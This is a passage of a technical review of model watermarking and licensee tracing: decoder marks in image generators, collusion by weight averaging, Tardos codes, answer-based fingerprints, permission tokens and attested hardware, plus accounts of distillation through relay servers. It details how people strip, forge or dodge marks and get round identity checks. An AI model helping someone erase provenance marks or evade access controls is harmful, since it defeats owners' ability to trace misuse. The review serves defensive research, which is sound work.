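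### Image quality and damage to the mark

Fei and colleagues tested their method on two image-generation tasks and two image-editing tasks.

| Task | FID without mark | FID with mark | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, COCO | 23.26 | 24.03 | 99.57% |
| Generation, ImageNet | 24.23 | 25.46 | 99.61% |
| Editing, MagicBrush | 19.92 | 22.18 | 99.49% |
| Editing, InstructPix2Pix | 13.21 | 13.06 | 99.46% |

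They describe the accuracy as above 99.5%, but it was slightly lower on the editing tasks. The shortfall doesn't matter in practice because the threshold allows seven wrong bits. They also say the mark changed the FID for editing by less than 0.5, but on MagicBrush it rose by 2.26. Other methods that mark the decoder had similar losses there. In COCO photographs, pixels rebuilt with the mark typically differed from those rebuilt without it by about 6.5 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see.

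The new method is no more accurate than some older ones on unaltered images. A 2023 method that Fei's team first designed for generative adversarial networks read 99.60% of bits correctly on COCO, and Stable Signature read 99.48%.

**Edits to the image.** The extractor read 90.5% of the bits correctly after cropping and 92.0% after JPEG compression. That left the average image with 43 or 44 correct bits, slightly above the threshold. If errors occur independently, about 8% of the cropped images and 3% of the compressed ones would fall below it.

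Owners are more likely to identify a user if they find several of that user's images. When Fernandez and colleagues cropped, brightened and compressed images marked with Stable Signature, they could identify the user 40% of the time from a single image and about 80% of the time from three images by the same user.

A licensee can also try to remove the mark by passing images through a neural network that compresses and rebuilds them. Fei and colleagues report that an attacker had to accept a loss of more than 3 decibels in image quality to bring the accuracy down to 75%. But the attacker only needs to get it below 85%, the level the owner's threshold requires, and this should degrade the images less.

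**Changes to the model.** The new method does best against fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps of training without the mark loss, the extractor still read more than 90% of the bits. Without the regularisation loss, accuracy was about seven percentage points lower. Stable Signature, WOUAF and the 2023 method held up less well.

The mark also survived pruning better than other methods' marks, except at 50% pruning, where the 2023 method kept more bits. At that level, the images were too poor to use.

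Deleting the module removes the mark but also makes the model useless. The extractor then gets about half the bits right, the same as guessing, and image quality drops, with the FID rising from 24 to 185.

### Replacing the decoder

A licensee may be able to leave the module alone and replace the whole decoder. The owner's training does not change the network that removes the noise, so its output still fits the original decoder. The original decoder in these experiments was Stable Diffusion's, which anyone can download. Putting it back would give the licensee an unmarked, full-quality model without any training.

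Fei and colleagues argue that an attacker has to choose between a traceable model and a useless one, but they did not test replacing the marked decoder with a public, unmarked version. To prevent this, the owner would need a decoder whose unmarked version has never been public. Even then, a licensee with enough computing power could retrain the decoder on clean images, a weakness that *A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (2024) points out in earlier methods of this kind.

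An original, unmarked decoder also helps a licensee remove the mark from finished images. Fernandez and colleagues passed marked images through several compression networks. The generator's own unmarked encoder and decoder worked best, erasing the mark while keeping image quality high.

The owner could instead mark the network that removes the noise, which is harder to replace because it does most of the image generation. But in Fei and colleagues' comparison, AquaLoRA, which does this, got only 95.4% of bits right on COCO and had a slightly worse FID than the methods that mark the decoder.

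### What a marked image cannot show

The mark identifies a copy of the model, and many people may use the same copy. If a company gives 500 employees access to its copy, all their images carry the same mark. Images made by customers of a website that runs on the copy, or by a thief who stole the copy, also carry that mark.

A hosted service can make the mark more specific because each request comes from an identifiable account. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes a service that writes the user's platform ID into each image. Licensees who offer the model to their own customers could do the same, but the owner would have to rely on them to keep the marking switched on and the records accurate. Even then, the ID identifies only the account that made the request, not the person who typed the prompt.

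A marked image might not be AI-generated. Fei and colleagues train their decoder to mark real photographs that it has rebuilt from compressed versions, so a genuine photograph that a customer uploads to a licensee's editing service could come back with the licensee's mark after only a minor edit.

Someone can also make a harmless image harmful after the model produces it, for instance by adding a false caption. Placing text over an image marked with Stable Signature left about 99% of the mark's bits readable, so the mark would still identify the licensee whose copy made the original.

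Fernandez and colleagues also warn that an attacker who has the extractor and one image from another user's copy could forge that user's mark on an ordinary image. The owner therefore has to keep the extractor private, which makes it harder for an accused licensee to check the evidence.

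## What happens when licensees combine their copies

When each licensee has a different copy, two licensees can compare theirs to see where they differ, and they can blur both marks by averaging the weights, without any training. Researchers call this collusion. It may take only one dishonest customer. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) point out in *BlackCATT* that when organisations train a model together, someone can pose as two participants to get two copies. A customer could similarly buy two licences under different names.

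### How averaging hides the colluders

Suppose the owner stores each bit of a mark in one weight, raising the weight by 0.01 for a 1 and lowering it by 0.01 for a 0. If the original weight is 0.50, licensee A, who has a 1, gets 0.51, and licensee B, who has a 0, gets 0.49. If they average their copies, the weight returns to 0.50, and the owner can read neither bit. But if both licensees have a 1, the average is 0.51, and the owner can still read the bit.

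With eight-bit marks, the result might look like this:

| Copy | Bits | Match with the averaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee A | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Licensee B | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Averaged copy, as the owner reads it | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | |
| Licensee C, who is innocent | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 8 of 8 |

The four bits that A and B share survive when they combine their copies. At the other four positions the reading could go either way, so each colluder matches about half of those and about 75% of the bits overall. C, who had nothing to do with the leak, happens to match all eight.

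Real marks behave in much the same way. Fei and colleagues averaged pairs of marked image generators, testing four older marking methods and their own method without its protection against collusion. The marks in the resulting images matched each colluder's mark at only 71% to 77% of the bits. For the four of these five methods that mark the decoder, image quality stayed about the same as for a single copy.

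Larger groups are harder to trace. With 20 colluders, the match for three of the older methods fell to between 56% and 58%, not far above the 50% that an unrelated licensee would get. These figures are close to those a majority vote on each bit would give, which are 75% for three colluders, 69% for five and 59% for 20.

A longer mark makes a perfect accidental match very unlikely, but innocent licensees are still at risk of being accused. With 48 bits, each of two colluders matches about 36. If the owner has 10,000 licensees with random marks, there is a 67% chance that at least one innocent licensee matches 37 or more. An owner who accused the closest match would therefore often accuse the wrong licensee.

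A strict threshold rarely flags innocent licensees but misses many colluders. Fei and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag one licensee in 10,000, and it caught a given colluder only 41% to 53% of the time.

### Tardos codes

One answer is to choose the codewords so that a combined copy still contains evidence against the people who made it. The mathematician Gábor Tardos introduced the best-known codes of this kind in 2003 to trace pirated digital content.

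The codes rely on the marking assumption. If all the colluders have the same symbol at some position, they cannot tell that the position carries a mark, so the symbol remains in the combined copy. Where their symbols differ, they can choose which one appears in the combined copy, but they cannot produce a symbol that none of them has.

To create the codewords, the owner secretly chooses how likely each symbol is at each position. In a code with two symbols, 1 might have a probability of 10% at the first position and 80% at the second. The owner then uses these probabilities to draw each licensee's symbols at random. The probabilities usually make one symbol much more likely than the others, so colluders' copies often have the same symbol at a position, and the colluders have to leave it as it is. The owner can add a licensee by drawing a new codeword, without changing anyone else's.

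**Scoring a suspect.** The owner reads the symbols from the suspect model and gives every licensee a score. If the symbol at a position has probability p, a licensee who has the same symbol gains

√((1 − p)/p)

and a licensee who has a different one loses

√(p/(1 − p))

Sharing a rare symbol is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. If p is 10%, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts 0.33. If p is 80%, a match adds only 0.5 and a mismatch subtracts 2. An innocent licensee's gains and losses cancel out on average. In the first case, for example, 10% · 3 equals 90% · 0.33. The owner adds up each licensee's points across all positions and accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

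**Why the length grows with the square of the coalition.** An innocent licensee's score wanders around zero by chance. Over m positions it typically strays by √m, and for long codes the threshold has to be about

√(2m · ln(1/ε))

where ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent person.

The colluders' scores grow steadily instead, because every symbol in the combined copy belongs to at least one of them. In the two-symbol version, their combined score rises by about 0.64 points per position, whichever symbols they show. Over m positions, each of c colluders therefore gets about 0.64 · m/c points on average. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's score. Making the code four times as long makes up for this, because it quadruples the points but only doubles the threshold.

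Setting the average colluder's score equal to the threshold gives

m ≈ 4.9 · c² · ln(1/ε)

If the chance of accusing any given innocent licensee is set at one in a million, the code needs about 270 positions against two colluders and about 6,800 against ten. At these lengths the average colluder only just reaches the threshold, so an owner needs a longer code to be confident of catching someone. Codes with more possible symbols at each position need fewer positions.

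The 48-bit marks in image generators are therefore much too short, even for two colluders. Collecting more images doesn't help much, because they all carry the same 48 bits. Fei and colleagues cite the marks' short length as one reason for not using such codes.

### Tracing a coalition from its averaged weights

Language models have more room for codewords. PPMoE, which builds each licensee's copy of a mixture-of-experts model from adapters trained once, draws its codewords the way a Tardos code does. An owner who has the weights of an averaged copy can also learn more from them than the marking assumption implies, because each adapter's share of the weights shows what fraction of the colluders had its symbol. If two of five colluders had symbol 3 at some position, the owner finds the adapter for that symbol at two-fifths strength.

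Those fractions still don't always identify the coalition. For example, four licensees might have the two-symbol codewords 00, 11, 01 and 10. Averaging the copies with 00 and 11 gives half of each symbol at both positions, and so does averaging the copies with 01 and 10. The results are identical, so nobody could tell which pair made the averaged copy. In PPMoE, the model's owner accuses no one when the evidence is ambiguous in this way.

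*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports tests with coalitions of 2 to 100 members. The table gives the size of the largest coalition in which the owner identified at least one member in every trial. The number in brackets is the size of the largest coalition in which the owner identified all members.

| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
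|---|---|---|---|
| 4 symbols, 8 positions | 8 (5) | 3 (2) | None |
| 4 symbols, 16 positions | 30 (20) | 8 (8) | 5 (5) |
| 4 symbols, 32 positions | 100 (64) | 20 (16) | 8 (8) |
| 16 symbols, 8 positions | 100 (64) | 20 (20) | 8 (8) |
| 16 symbols, 12 positions | 100 (64) | 64 (50) | 20 (20) |

The smallest code has 65,536 codewords, enough to give 10,000 licensees one each, but it can't reliably trace even two colluders. Ten thousand licensees can form about 50 million pairs. At each of the eight positions, a pair can have the same symbol (four possibilities) or two different ones (six), so there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible patterns. Some patterns are much more common than others, and many pairs share a pattern with another pair. With 16 symbols and 12 positions, there are about 4 · 10²⁵ possible patterns for a pair.

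The strongest code in the table traces 20 colluders among 10,000 licensees, probably more than most owners would ever face. But it needs 192 adapters instead of the usual 64, and it uses all 192 experts available for marking in OLMoE, the smallest model tested. Assigning two experts to each symbol would make the mark more resistant to the removal of experts, but OLMoE would then have room for only four 16-symbol positions instead of 12.

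All five models gave identical results, which suggests that the owner could read the averages almost perfectly and that only the code limited the tracing. This was an easy case, though, because the colluders only averaged their weights and the owner could examine the resulting weights.

Liu, Shin and Wang did not test colluders who combine their copies in another way or who fine-tune the result. They also did not test tracing from a combined model's answers, which would probably be harder because averaging two copies halves the strength of any adapter that only one of them has. The designated expert might then no longer be among the router's top choices.

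### Secret questions shared among copies

If colluders offer the combined model only as an online service, the owner can examine only its answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train each copy to give unusual answers to hundreds of secret questions. A copy that has learned a particular answer gives it when asked the question, while other copies usually answer differently.

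The questions are ordinary English text of 16 tokens, so a service can't easily filter them out. Random answers would be easy to recognise, but teaching a model many of them damages it. Nasery and colleagues instead choose an answer that is possible but unlikely under the original model. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones until the skipped tokens total at least 80%, and choose one of the next three at random. If the probabilities are 50%, 25%, 10%, 4%, 3% and 2%, they skip the first three tokens and choose one of the last three.

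The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 24,576 such pairs without a significant loss of accuracy. Earlier methods were limited to a few hundred. When the researchers taught the model 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions, more than 60% of the pairs survived.

If every copy had its own questions, colluders could avoid detection by running several copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each question to a random subset of the copies, so that the colluders' copies can share a question and agree on the answer. In their test, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given question.

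To trace a service, the owner asks it all the questions. Each time the service gives the secret answer, the owner adds a point to every copy that learned that answer, then accuses the copy with the most points. This method is similar to the Tardos score but simpler. The colluders can hide any answer that only some of their copies know, but if all their copies agree, they have no reason to suspect the question.

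Nasery and colleagues considered an owner with 2,048 copies and coalitions of three. The coalitions took a majority vote, gave the minority's answer, refused to answer when their copies disagreed, or followed the best strategy the researchers could find. With 2,048 questions, three colluding copies have about 29 in common, and an innocent copy would have learned only about 7 of those. Detection was nearly perfect once there were more than 2,048 questions.

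Larger coalitions are much harder to catch, because the shared questions disappear quickly. A fourth colluder would reduce the 29 to about 7. Nasery and colleagues proved that the owner can still catch at least one member if the total number of questions is at least on the order of

2ᴷ · Kᴷ⁺¹ · log(N/δ)

where K is the number of colluders, N is the number of copies and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This grows far faster than K². Going from three colluders to four multiplies it by about 25.

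Nasery and colleagues argue that large coalitions are unlikely, since running K models for every answer costs K times as much. That is a good argument for colluders who compare answers, but those who average their models' weights run only one model. The paper does not test averaging several marked copies, but it does test averaging a marked model with Llama's unmarked chat version. With equal shares, 61% of 1,024 pairs survived, but only about 10% did when the marked model had a 20% share. Averaging five copies equally gives each a 20% share, so it would probably erase most of the answers trained into only one copy, while those trained into all five should survive.

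The owner has to fine-tune a separate copy for each licensee so that it learns roughly 500 pairs. This usually takes only a few passes through the pairs. PPMoE makes a copy in seconds on a desktop computer.

Investigations use up questions too. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, a question becomes public after the owner asks it once. An owner who asks all 2,048 questions to trace one service would then need a new set for the next. If each copy could hold 24,576 pairs, the owner could spread about 101,000 questions among the copies, enough for roughly 49 investigations. Each copy must therefore hold many more than the 500 pairs that a single test requires, although when a copy learns more pairs, a smaller share of the answers survives fine-tuning.

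### Training marks to survive averaging

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues designed BlackCATT for federated learning, where a central server sends every participant a working copy of the model. The method combines a Tardos code with checks that need only the model's answers.

All the copies have the same 250 trigger images, but each copy is trained to label them differently. One participant's copy might label the first image a truck and another's a frog. The labels are the symbols of the codeword, so a classifier with 100 categories provides 100 possible symbols.

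Training the copies separately is not enough to identify colluders. When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues averaged two such copies, the combined model often gave a label that neither copy had learned, such as "bird". That label breaks the marking assumption and can't be used as evidence against either colluder.

The server therefore rehearses collusion during training. It averages a participant's copy with each of five others and adds a penalty unless the averaged copy gives one of the two right labels:

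penalty = min(error on the first copy's labels, error on the second copy's labels)

This penalty allows the averaged model to output either colluder's label, but not a third one. The server also adjusts the trigger images so that smaller differences between the copies are enough to separate the labels. For models with batch normalisation, a further penalty keeps the copies' outputs on ordinary images similar, because otherwise the copies diverge and training one no longer improves the others.

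With 20 participants, the finished system caught at least one member of every two-person coalition in 100 trials, both for a VGG16 classifier with 10 categories and for a ResNet-18 with 100. For coalitions of five, it succeeded every time on ResNet-18 but only 46% of the time on VGG16. The larger number of categories probably helped. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note that researchers often consider a 50% chance of being caught a sufficient deterrent.

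The method also mostly withstood colluders who took whole layers at random from different copies. When colluders averaged their copies, deleted some weights and fine-tuned the result on their own data, the method was still likely to catch coalitions of up to three on the 10-category task and up to four on the 100-category task. This is a tougher test than PPMoE's, and a real coalition would probably try something similar.

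BlackCATT is harder to use for ordinary licensing because the server has to hold every copy and train each one repeatedly. The largest test had 60 participants. Selling a finished model to customers at different times would require a different procedure, since the images and labels would have to work for copies that don't exist yet. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They suggest that a generative model would need a private classifier to turn its output into labels.

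### Making combined copies useless

The other defense is to prevent colluders from getting a working model. Averaging normally works because the marked copies have nearly identical weights, so their average is also a good model. Fei and colleagues' anti-collusion transformation makes the copies' weights very different without changing any copy's output.

The owner changes the small module that carries the licensee's mark, which has a scale factor between two layers of weights. The owner reorders and rescales the module's weights, much as Fernandez and colleagues do to mark language models, and flips signs in pairs so that the flips cancel out. All these changes differ from licensee to licensee.

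This example follows one channel and ignores the shift that the module also adds. Licensee A's copy has the values 2, 1.1 and 3, which multiply to 6.6. Licensee B's has 2, 0.9 and 3, which multiply to 5.4. Averaging the copies gives 2, 1.0 and 3, which multiply to 6.0, and the combined model works well. If the owner flips two signs in B's copy, its values become −2, 0.9 and −3. They still multiply to 5.4, so B notices no difference. But averaging the copies now gives 0, 1.0 and 0, so the channel outputs zero.

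When two colluders averaged their copies, the FID, an error score for image quality, was about 23 without the transformation and 79 with it. Even a mixture of 90% of one copy and 10% of the other produced severely damaged images. Adding more colluders didn't help. With ten copies, pixels were typically off by about 68 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 7 or 8 for the older marking methods. Choosing each weight at random from one of two copies, or always keeping the larger weight, also ruined the images.

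However, the transformation does not make colluders easier to trace. The combined copy's mark still matched each colluder's at only about 75% of the bits, the same as without the transformation. If colluders can restore the image quality, they are as hard to identify as before, and a June 2026 study found that attackers can undo such weight-level defences.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues cite DeepDIST, a 2024 framework that also makes merged models perform badly. The random matrices in Hot-Swap MarkBoard also stop colluders from exchanging branches.

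Such defences can also hinder legitimate work. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues rejected anti-collusion transformations because federated learning depends on participants combining what their copies have learned. Fei and colleagues expect fewer conflicts in image generators, because people who customise these models usually change the part that removes noise, not the decoder.

### Choosing between the two answers

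| Method | What happens to a combined copy | Largest coalition handled | Work for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Shin and Wang | The owner traces it from the weights | 20 among 10,000 licensees | Merge adapters, in seconds |
| Nasery and colleagues | The owner traces it from the answers | 3 among 2,048 copies | A fine-tuning run with about 500 pairs |
| Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues | The owner traces it from the answers | 5 among 20 participants, on one of two tasks | Repeated training on the server |
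| Fei and colleagues | It produces ruined images | 20 copies | Compute and scramble one small module |

Fei and colleagues object to tracing codes mainly because they work only after colluders have made and released a model. This matters most to an owner who fears misuse by anonymous buyers, since identifying the original licensees doesn't get the model back. Scrambling the weights also takes up no space in the mark, so it is practical for image generators with short marks.

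Codes are the safer choice against determined colluders. If a transformation fails, the colluders have a good model that the owner may not be able to trace. A code weakens more gradually as the coalition grows, and even a moderate chance of exposure may deter people from joining. Colluders can see from the images whether they have defeated a transformation, but with a code they can't easily check whether they have avoided being traced, because only the owner knows the codewords.

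An owner could use both a transformation to stop casual merging and a code to trace anyone who gets past it. The combination seems feasible for language models because PPMoE's adapters are in attention layers, which also allow some changes that leave the output the same. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Liu, Shin and Wang tested it.

Whichever code the owner uses, its length depends on the largest coalition the owner expects. The licence price helps in estimating that size, because one customer can pose as several. If a licence costs $50, a pirate can collect 20 copies for $1,000, and a code that handles only five colluders offers little protection. At $100,000 per licence, the same 20 copies would cost $2 million. The owner has to choose the length before the first sale, since lengthening the code later would not protect the copies that customers already have.

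## Controlling use through hosting, per-use permission and protected hardware

An owner who sells copies cannot improve the marks in them after the sale. An owner who hosts the model instead can change the rules for every licensee at any time. Several proposals try to keep some of this control while letting licensees run the model on their own machines.

### Accounts, keys and logs

A hosted service gives each customer an account and an API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. The server checks that the key belongs to an active account, runs the model and usually records the request. If someone later finds a harmful output, the owner can search the records for it and suspend the account that requested it. CHIP's hosted mode works the same way but uses a passport instead of a key.

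This kind of tracing depends on what the provider knows about the account holder. An email address and a payment card reveal little, so the large AI companies have begun to ask some customers for more. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals being verified show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A separate company, Persona, holds the images.

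OpenAI has similar checks. According to its *API Organization Verification*, the company may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to open many verified accounts. But neither company checks everyone. Anthropic asks for verification in only a few situations, and OpenAI customers who fail can keep the access they already have.

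The checks are stricter for models that could do more damage. OpenAI runs a two-tier vetted programme for cybersecurity work called Daybreak Access. Its requirements for individuals include an identity check and hardware security keys, which are small physical devices for logging in. The keys prevent someone from getting into an account with only a stolen password.

Tracing misuse also requires records, which some customers don't want the provider to keep. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that researchers linked to foreign states abused arrangements under which the company retains no data. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention, along with evidence about the user's institution. A hospital that insists the provider keep no records is therefore asking for an arrangement that also helps malicious users hide.

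### When many people share an account

An API key identifies an account, but someone other than the account holder may be using it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

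Customers in China often reach American models through relay servers known as transfer stations. A relay's operator collects many accounts, issues its own keys to customers, and forwards their requests. Markovic (2026) explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the provider sees only the relay. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000.

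The latest version of the software that most relays run includes user management, per-user billing and prompt auditing. A relay operator may therefore know which customer sent a request, while the AI company does not. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) warns that the relays undermine both traceability and regional limits.

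*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who take payment through WeChat or Alipay. Resellers like these advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao.

Suspending accounts one by one does little against an operator with thousands of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 900 per account on average, which would not be unusual for a business customer. A limit on each account's requests would probably have missed the campaign, so the provider has to look for accounts that behave alike.

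Some of the people whose requests reached Claude didn't know they were using it. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and displayed the answers as Kimi's. Those customers had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator relying only on the key would have blamed the company for the attacks.

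Other evidence can sometimes show who is behind an account. Anthropic noticed that groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and it traced some accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek through data attached to the requests. Anthropic has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. A provider could also buy access from a relay, send an unusual prompt and search its own logs for that prompt. This would expose one of the relay's accounts but would not identify the relay's other customers.

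### Marking text for each user

Searching logs works only if the provider has kept them and nobody has changed the text much. A hidden mark in the wording is another way to find the account. In a hosted service, the owner controls the software that picks each token and can add the mark there, so it doesn't have to come from the weights.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely used method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before choosing a token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random, for instance into a green half and a red half. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Ordinary text is about half green, while marked text might be 70% green. To test a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the owner calculates

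z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is 5.7. Unmarked text would score above 5 less than once in three million times.

A service can mark text by user if it gives each account a different key. Text written with one account's key is about half green under any other account's key, so the service tries all the keys and looks for a high score. As with marked images, a search needs a stricter threshold than a check on one suspect. In a search through 10,000 accounts, raising the score threshold from 4 to 5 cuts the chance of a false match from 27% to about 0.3%.

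The stricter threshold doesn't require much more text. At 70% green, a typical text reaches a score of 4 after 100 tokens, 5 after about 156, and 6 after 225. A score of 6 is enough for a search through a million accounts. The search also takes little compute, because the test only requires counting, not running the model.

If there are very many accounts, the service could write an account number into the text bit by bit, with two keys for each bit, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Twenty bits need 40 keys and can distinguish about a million accounts. But each bit gets only a twentieth of the text, so the owner needs a longer sample to read the number reliably.

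These figures apply when the model has several plausible choices for the next token. When one token is almost certain to come next, as is often the case in computer code or a short factual answer, favouring green tokens changes little. A user can also weaken the mark by having another model rephrase the text. If the text was bought through a relay, the mark leads only to the relay's account.

### Permission for every use

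Cheng and colleagues' OML proposal would let licensees run a copy of the model while the owner still approves every use. The name stands for open access (anyone can download the model and run it locally), monetizable (the owner can charge for each use) and loyal (the model works well only with the owner's prior permission).

To use the model on an input x, the licensee first computes h(x), a short code such as a hash of the input, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it returns a permission token

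p = σ(h(x), k)

where k is the owner's secret key and σ is the procedure that creates tokens. The licensee then runs the model on x and p. A token for one input doesn't work for another.

The formal definition compares the protected model's answers with those of the original model. With a valid token, they may differ only slightly, and with an invalid one, they must differ by more than a larger set amount. The definition also limits how much slower the protected model may be. An attacker who can inspect the whole model and has collected some authorised answers must not be able to forge a token for a new input or build a version that works equally well without tokens.

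Even with a perfect implementation, the licensee would need a connection to the owner for each new input, so the model runs locally but not offline. Cheng and colleagues also want the permission step to enforce safety and ethical rules, but an owner who sees only a hash can't tell whether a request is harmful. The owner could refuse a particular customer or limit the number of requests, but judging a request would require seeing the input or putting a filter inside the protected part of the model.

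Authorised answers also help an attacker train a substitute. Cheng and colleagues prove that an attacker can learn the model once the number of answers N reaches

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. An attacker who wants half the error may need four times as many answers. The owner has to keep every attacker below this number.

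An owner can't use the formula alone to set the limit, because the theorem does not give the value of C and assumes an attacker who learns only from the owner's answers. The companies that distilled Claude already had capable models of their own, so they may have needed far fewer answers than such an attacker would. The limit also works only if the owner can recognise each customer across accounts, since someone with 3,500 accounts could otherwise get 3,500 times as many answers.

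### Ways to make the permission check hard to remove

A licensee can delete an ordinary permission check from the code, so Cheng and colleagues consider several ways to tie the check to the model's calculations.

**Obfuscation.** The owner scatters the check through the model and disguises the code. One trick changes the ReLU function, which normally turns negative numbers into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 1 − v)

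Here v is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it is not. With a valid token, the values −2, 0.3 and 4 become 0, 0.3 and 4, as usual. Without one, they become 1, 1 and 4, and such errors build up from layer to layer. The check hardly slows the model, but an attacker who finds the hidden check can set v to 1 everywhere. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such disguise eventually. A much stronger disguise, called indistinguishability obfuscation, would in theory make the check inseparable from the model, but it is too slow to use.

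**Computing on encrypted weights.** Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The licensee runs the encrypted model and gets an encrypted answer, which the owner decrypts only if the licensee has permission. The security rests on well-studied mathematical problems, but the calculations often take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long. An answer that normally takes two seconds would take from about half an hour to more than two days. A hospital that wanted a local copy for privacy would also lose that privacy, because the owner decrypts every answer.

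The owner can combine methods by protecting a small part of the model with encryption or special hardware and disguising the rest. An attacker then has to buy enough answers to train a replacement for the protected part. If that takes a million answers at one cent each, the attack costs $10,000 plus the cost of training. Raising the price per answer would make the attack more expensive, but honest customers would pay more too.

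### Why OML 1.0 acts after the fact

None of these options is both secure and fast enough for large models, so Cheng and colleagues built a version called OML 1.0 that lets users run the model without first getting a permission token. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give particular answers to secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are much like the marks that Nasery and colleagues tested.

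A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and promises to report every use. Investigators then pose as customers and ask some of the secret questions. If the service gives the secret answer but the company has not reported that request, the company loses its deposit.

If a company hides a fraction α of its requests, the chance that n test questions catch it is

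1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A company that hides 10% of its requests has an 88% chance of being caught after 20 test requests and a 99% chance after 44. This assumes the company can't recognise the tests. If it can, it could report every strange-looking request and hide only ordinary ones.

Cheng and colleagues embedded about a thousand question-and-answer pairs in a model with around 7 billion weights and kept its accuracy close to the original's. In tests with up to about 2,000 pairs, at least half survived further training.

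The scheme could work well for collecting fees, because a large enough deposit makes cheating unprofitable. It is much less useful against dangerous uses, because a licensee who wants instructions for an attack gets them immediately, and losing the deposit later doesn't undo the harm. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Investigators can test only services they can reach, so they would not notice a licensee who breaks the terms in private.

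### Encrypted weights and attested hardware

Special hardware can check for permission before the model runs, without the huge slowdown of homomorphic encryption. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's administrator can't inspect or alter. The model's owner distributes encrypted weights and releases the key only to an enclave that runs an approved program.

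1. The owner writes a program that runs the model, records the program's hash, and encrypts the weights.
2. The licensee downloads the encrypted weights and starts the program in an enclave on its own machine or a rented one.
3. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains the program's hash and the enclave's public key. The signature shows that the statement comes from a genuine processor.
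5. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on record. If the licensee has changed even one instruction, the hashes don't match and the owner refuses.
6. The owner encrypts the key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can read it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model on the licensee's data, and releases only the answers.

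A hospital could therefore use the model without showing its records to the owner, and the owner could license the model without revealing the weights. All licensees can download the same encrypted file, so adding another licensee takes little more than an attestation check and a key.

The owner also controls the software that runs the model, unlike with an ordinary copy. This software can limit the number of requests, refuse certain inputs and mark the text it produces for each licensee. The licensee can't switch the mark off, because changing the software would change its hash.

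To be able to revoke access, the owner can make the program require a new key each time it starts, or once a week. Longer intervals allow more offline use but give a licensee who breaks the terms more time before access ends. The program also needs a trustworthy clock, or the licensee could keep using an expired key by setting the time back.

**Products and costs.** Intel and AMD sell server processors with this protection, and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure rent them out. Cloud companies now also rent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI, with the same kind of protection. Cheng and colleagues considered the approach impractical for large models because enclaves were then available only on ordinary processors. The protection usually slows language models on GPUs by less than 10%. For many licensees, having to buy or rent compatible hardware is a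 bigger burden than the slowdown.

**Weaknesses.** The owner has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing or memory use. A licensee with its own server can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered the key that signs attestations from a current Intel server by tapping its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary computer look like an enclave and receive the key to the weights.

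One successful attack is enough to release the model to everyone, and if every licensee has the same weights, the owner can't tell from them who extracted the model. An owner who wants to trace such a leak should mark each licensee's copy differently before encrypting it, which takes seconds with merged adapters. Renting the hardware from a large cloud provider also lowers the risk, since the licensee can't physically reach the machine.

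An enclave does not stop a licensee from reselling the model's answers or using them to train another model. Relays could appear here as well, since a licensee can forward other people's requests to its own enclave.

### Licences for AI chips

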